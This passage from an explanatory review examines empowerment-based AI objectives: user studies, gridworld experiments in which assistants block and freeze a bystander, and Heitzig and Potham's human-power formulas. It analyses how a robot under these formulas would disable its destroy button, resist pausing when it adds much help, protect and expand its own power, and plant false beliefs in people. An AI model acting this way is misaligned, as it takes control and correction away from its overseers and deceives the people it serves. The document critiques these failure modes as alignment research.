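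In a study with 18 human programmers, 14 said they would rather use the Empower assistant than an untrained one limited to short suggestions. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained assistant, and people accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. This version of Empower used η = 4, which lowers the cut-off to about 6%, so it was much less strict about predictability than the version in the simulations.

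The study measured what people liked and how they edited, but not what they became able to do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that training systems for short-term user satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment.

### When help for one person harms another

All these assistants served one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander whom the assistant was not instructed to help. They define disempowerment as how much lower the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over an episode, is than it would have been with a reference assistant.

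They prove a condition for such a drop. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. If the trained assistant's extra use of trade-offs, added up over the episode, is at least η, and everything else it does differently raises the bystander's empowerment by at most ε, then the bystander's empowerment falls overall whenever ηδ > ε. The proof does little more than add up gains and losses, but it makes clear that harm depends on what the assistant chooses as well as on the layout of the room.

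The experiments used random 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each type of assistant. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
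| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some grids, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. In others, it built a narrow passage and blocked it. The assistants that inferred goals froze the bystander repeatedly, probably because the bystander's movements got in the user's way. The assistants that used empowerment may have had less reason to freeze anyone because their calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

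The percentages depend on the reference assistant, which acted at random. Any drop counts as disempowerment, so a rate near 50% means the bystander did worse than with a random assistant about half the time. In one grid, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the trained assistant left the box where it was. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, the trained assistant would have done no harm.

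The obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant working only for the user had disempowered the bystander. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and had no significant effect in the rest. It also reduced the user's reward. They weighted the two people equally and note that no choice of weights is obviously right.

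### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula for weighing people against each other and a different measure of each person's power. They object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of achieving goals. Their measure starts with goals, each defined as a set of states a person might want to bring about. The system, which they call a robot, has a model of how people would act given each goal, but no beliefs about which goals they actually have.

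The goal-attainment capability C_g(s) is 1 if the present state s already satisfies goal g. Otherwise it is

C_g(s) = γ_h · expected value of C_g(s′)

where s′ is the next state and γ_h is the person's discount factor. If the world ends without the goal being met, C_g is 0. The capability is therefore the probability that the person reaches the goal, discounted for delay. Relative reachability uses the same kind of quantity, but it assumes the best possible policy. Here, the person follows the behaviour that the robot's model predicts, mistakes included.

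A person's individual power is

I = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)²

Suppose a person has two buttons, and each always leads to its own room. Ignoring delay and counting only goals about rooms, two goals have a capability of 1, so the person's power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Now suppose there are four rooms, and each button leads at random to one of two rooms that the other button can't reach. Someone who wants a particular room can press the right button but gets there only half the time, so each of the four goals has a capability of ½. Squaring the capabilities gives a power of log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Without squaring, it would be log₂(4 × ½) = 1 bit, the same as with reliable buttons. Ordinary empowerment is also 1 bit in both cases.

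Squaring has a drawback when one goal is unlikely to be attained. If a person can attain two goals with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the squares add up to 0.82. If the robot makes the first goal certain and the second impossible, they add up to 1. The robot would therefore make this change even if the person cared only about the second goal.

### Adding up people, time and uncertainty

To combine individuals, Heitzig and Potham use

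P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h)

where I_h is the power of person h and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. The 2026 paper allows any ξ above 0. An earlier version, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, recommended at least 1 and used 1.

With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have an aggregate power of −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If one has 2 bits and the other has none, their aggregate power is −log₂(¼ + 1) ≈ −0.32, so the robot prefers the equal distribution. The robot has this preference for every permitted ξ, because the sum inside the logarithm is larger in the unequal case by (1 − 2^(−ξ))², which is positive.

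The value of ξ matters more when the robot could take away someone's last choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gains to k other people who start with 1 bit each can offset reducing one person from 1 bit to 0. With ξ = 1, one other person's gains can't offset the loss. With two others, the robot would take away the choice if both ended up with more than 2 bits. With a million others, it would do so if each gained more than about 1.4 millionths of a bit. Ensuring that no gains to a million others could offset the loss requires a ξ of about 20.

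The next formula combines aggregate power over time and across possible futures:

L = −log₂ of the expected value of [Σ_t γ_r^t · 2^(−η P_t)]^ρ

P_t is aggregate power t steps from now, and γ_r is the robot's discount factor. η and ρ set the robot's aversion to uneven power over time and to uncertainty. When both are above 0, the robot prefers human power to be steady and predictable.

Both sums have the awkward property that adding people lowers the result, because every person with limited power adds to the sum inside P. With ξ = 1, one person with 1 bit of power gives P = 1, and two such people give P = 0. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise, as they do in welfare economics.

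Longer futures score worse in the same way. For a single person with ξ, η and ρ equal to 1 and γ_r = 0.9, three steps with 1 bit each give L ≈ −0.44. L is higher, at 0, if the world ends at the first step with the person at 0 bits. The designer can correct this by making the end state repeat forever, so that the loss counts at every later step.

Finally, the robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(β_r Q), where Q is the long-term power the action leads to, adjusted for uncertainty. In the example with two people, Q is 0 for an action that leads to the equal distribution and −0.32 for one that leads to the unequal distribution. The robot chooses equality about 75% of the time with β_r = 5 and about 99% with β_r = 20. Heitzig and Potham prefer this soft rule to strict maximisation because the formula will almost certainly omit some aspects of power, and a strict maximiser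 might push those to extremes. But under the soft rule, the robot sometimes takes an action that has a lower Q and really is worse.

### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from axioms, but not all of it.

| Quantity | What follows from the axioms | What they chose |
|---|---|---|
| Capability C | A general form based on the average over next states | The simplest case, a discounted probability |
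| Individual power I | A logarithm of summed powers, with an exponent above 1 | The exponent 2, and bits as the unit |
| Aggregate power P | The exponential form, with ξ above 0 | The value of ξ |
| Power over time | One of three forms | The form that is averse to unevenness, and the values of η and γ_r |
| Long-term power L | One of three forms | The form that is averse to uncertainty, and the value of ρ |
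| Decision rule | No unique form | The exponential rule, and the value of β_r |

Their main argument for the exponent 2 is symmetry. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty, their power is log₂ k. If each outcome happens with probability 1/k whatever the person does, an exponent of 2 makes their power −log₂ k, which is the same distance below zero.

The axioms contain value judgements too. The exponent has to be above 1 because, under one axiom, shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, which causes the trouble with long shots. Another axiom treats all goals alike, which raises the same problems as counting options. Heitzig and Potham recognise this and suggest using every state of the model as a goal, but the count then depends on how finely the model divides the world. They also accept that some axioms, especially those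 on inequality, may look extreme, and defend them on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights.

### Menus, confirmations and commitments

Several of their predictions follow from including human error in the calculation. Suppose the robot can offer a person any number of options, k, and the person chooses with a rationality of β_h, where a higher value means fewer mistakes. The best menu has about

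k = (e^(β_h) − 1) / (ζ − 1)

options, where ζ is the exponent in individual power. With ζ = 2 and β_h = 2, this is about six. Six options give the person 1.09 bits of power, compared with 0.63 for two options and 0.65 for twenty. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would keep adding options.

In another example, a person chooses between two irreversible actions and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robot commits in advance to how many matching answers it needs before it acts. With γ_h = 0.99, the person's capability for either goal is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The robot therefore asks for one confirmation and then obeys. If it never obeyed, neither goal would be attainable.

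The robot also has a reason to commit itself in other situations, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. Heitzig and Potham prove this for one perfectly rational person whose goals don't depend on whether the robot makes a commitment. They expect, but have not proved, that the robot would usually follow social norms and divide resources equally.

In 2025 they tested the approach in a small simulated grid. A locked door stood between a person and part of the grid, and only the robot could fetch the key. In all five training runs, the robot learned to get the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. The objective can therefore produce a useful sequence of actions in a simple case. The simulation had only one person and no off switch, so it didn't test the formulas for sharing power or the predictions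 about shutdown. The 2026 paper adds no new simulations.

### Would the robot let people pause it?

Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. A working pause button gives a person 1 extra bit of power, because they can choose whether to pause the robot. But while the robot is paused, the person loses its help. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot would usually disable the destroy button, since being destroyed would end its help permanently. It would leave the pause button working unless people used it too often or depended on the robot too much. In their numerical example, the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, and the robot leaves the pause button working if the chance of being paused at each step is below about 1 in 11.

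Their proof contains an error that makes the robot look far more tolerant than it is. For a person with y bits, the formula for long-term power requires the term 2^(−ξηy), but the proof uses y^(−ξη). With the correct term and ξ = η = 1, the robot prefers a working pause button to having neither button only if

p < 1 / (γ_r (2^d − 1))

where p is the chance of being paused at each step and d is the number of bits that the robot's help adds. With γ_r = 0.99, the limits are:

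| Bits added by the robot's help | Highest chance of a pause that the robot accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | any |
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

So in their example the limit is about 1 in 1,000. Bits add across independent choices, so a robot that gives someone ten separate yes-or-no choices adds 10 bits. A general-purpose assistant could easily add more, so the most useful systems would be the least willing to be paused.

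Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot resists only when resisting increases human power as the formula measures it, so it isn't clear that resistance is undesirable. But the robot relies on its own estimate of how much it helps, and people need a pause button most when that estimate is wrong. One of their proposed additions might reduce this problem. The designer could build into the robot's model a small chance that it will break down or start working to reduce human power. They suggest this to keep people from becoming too dependent on the robot, but it should also make being able to stop the robot more valuable.

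### Models of people, unwanted options and capable helpers

An assistant that ignores people's goals still needs a good model of how they behave. In the menu example, the robot gives a person one option instead of two if it thinks they have less than about a 71% chance of picking the one they want. A robot that underestimates people would therefore take choices away from them and count this as an increase in their power. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in the model could lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach.

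The robot may also preserve options that people would gladly give up, as with the hovering lander and the couple who want a child. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, which works better when the goals are clear. Heitzig and Potham describe a similar compromise, in which the robot gives more weight to goals it has inferred are likely. This should help with unwanted options, but it brings back the risk of inferring the wrong goals, which is why researchers chose to ignore goals.

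A robot with this objective has an indirect reason to gain power, because a more capable robot can do more for people. Heitzig and Potham expect it to protect its own existence. They also describe a robot that does research and shares its findings, some of which only the robot can understand, so its power grows faster than anyone else's. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people's power grows too. Their view assumes that the robot will keep the same objective and measure human power accurately. People would find it harder to correct a mistake in either the objective or the measure once the robot was much more powerful than they were.

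The robot might even give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing differences between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot predicts.

They also propose using human power as a floor. The robot would do an ordinary task for its user, but could take an action only if the expected long-term result was at least as good as keeping aggregate human power at its present level forever. This gives the robot no reason to push human power higher, though it could still acquire capabilities for its task or to prevent a loss. Sometimes no action may meet the condition, so the designer would have to decide in advance what the robot should do then.
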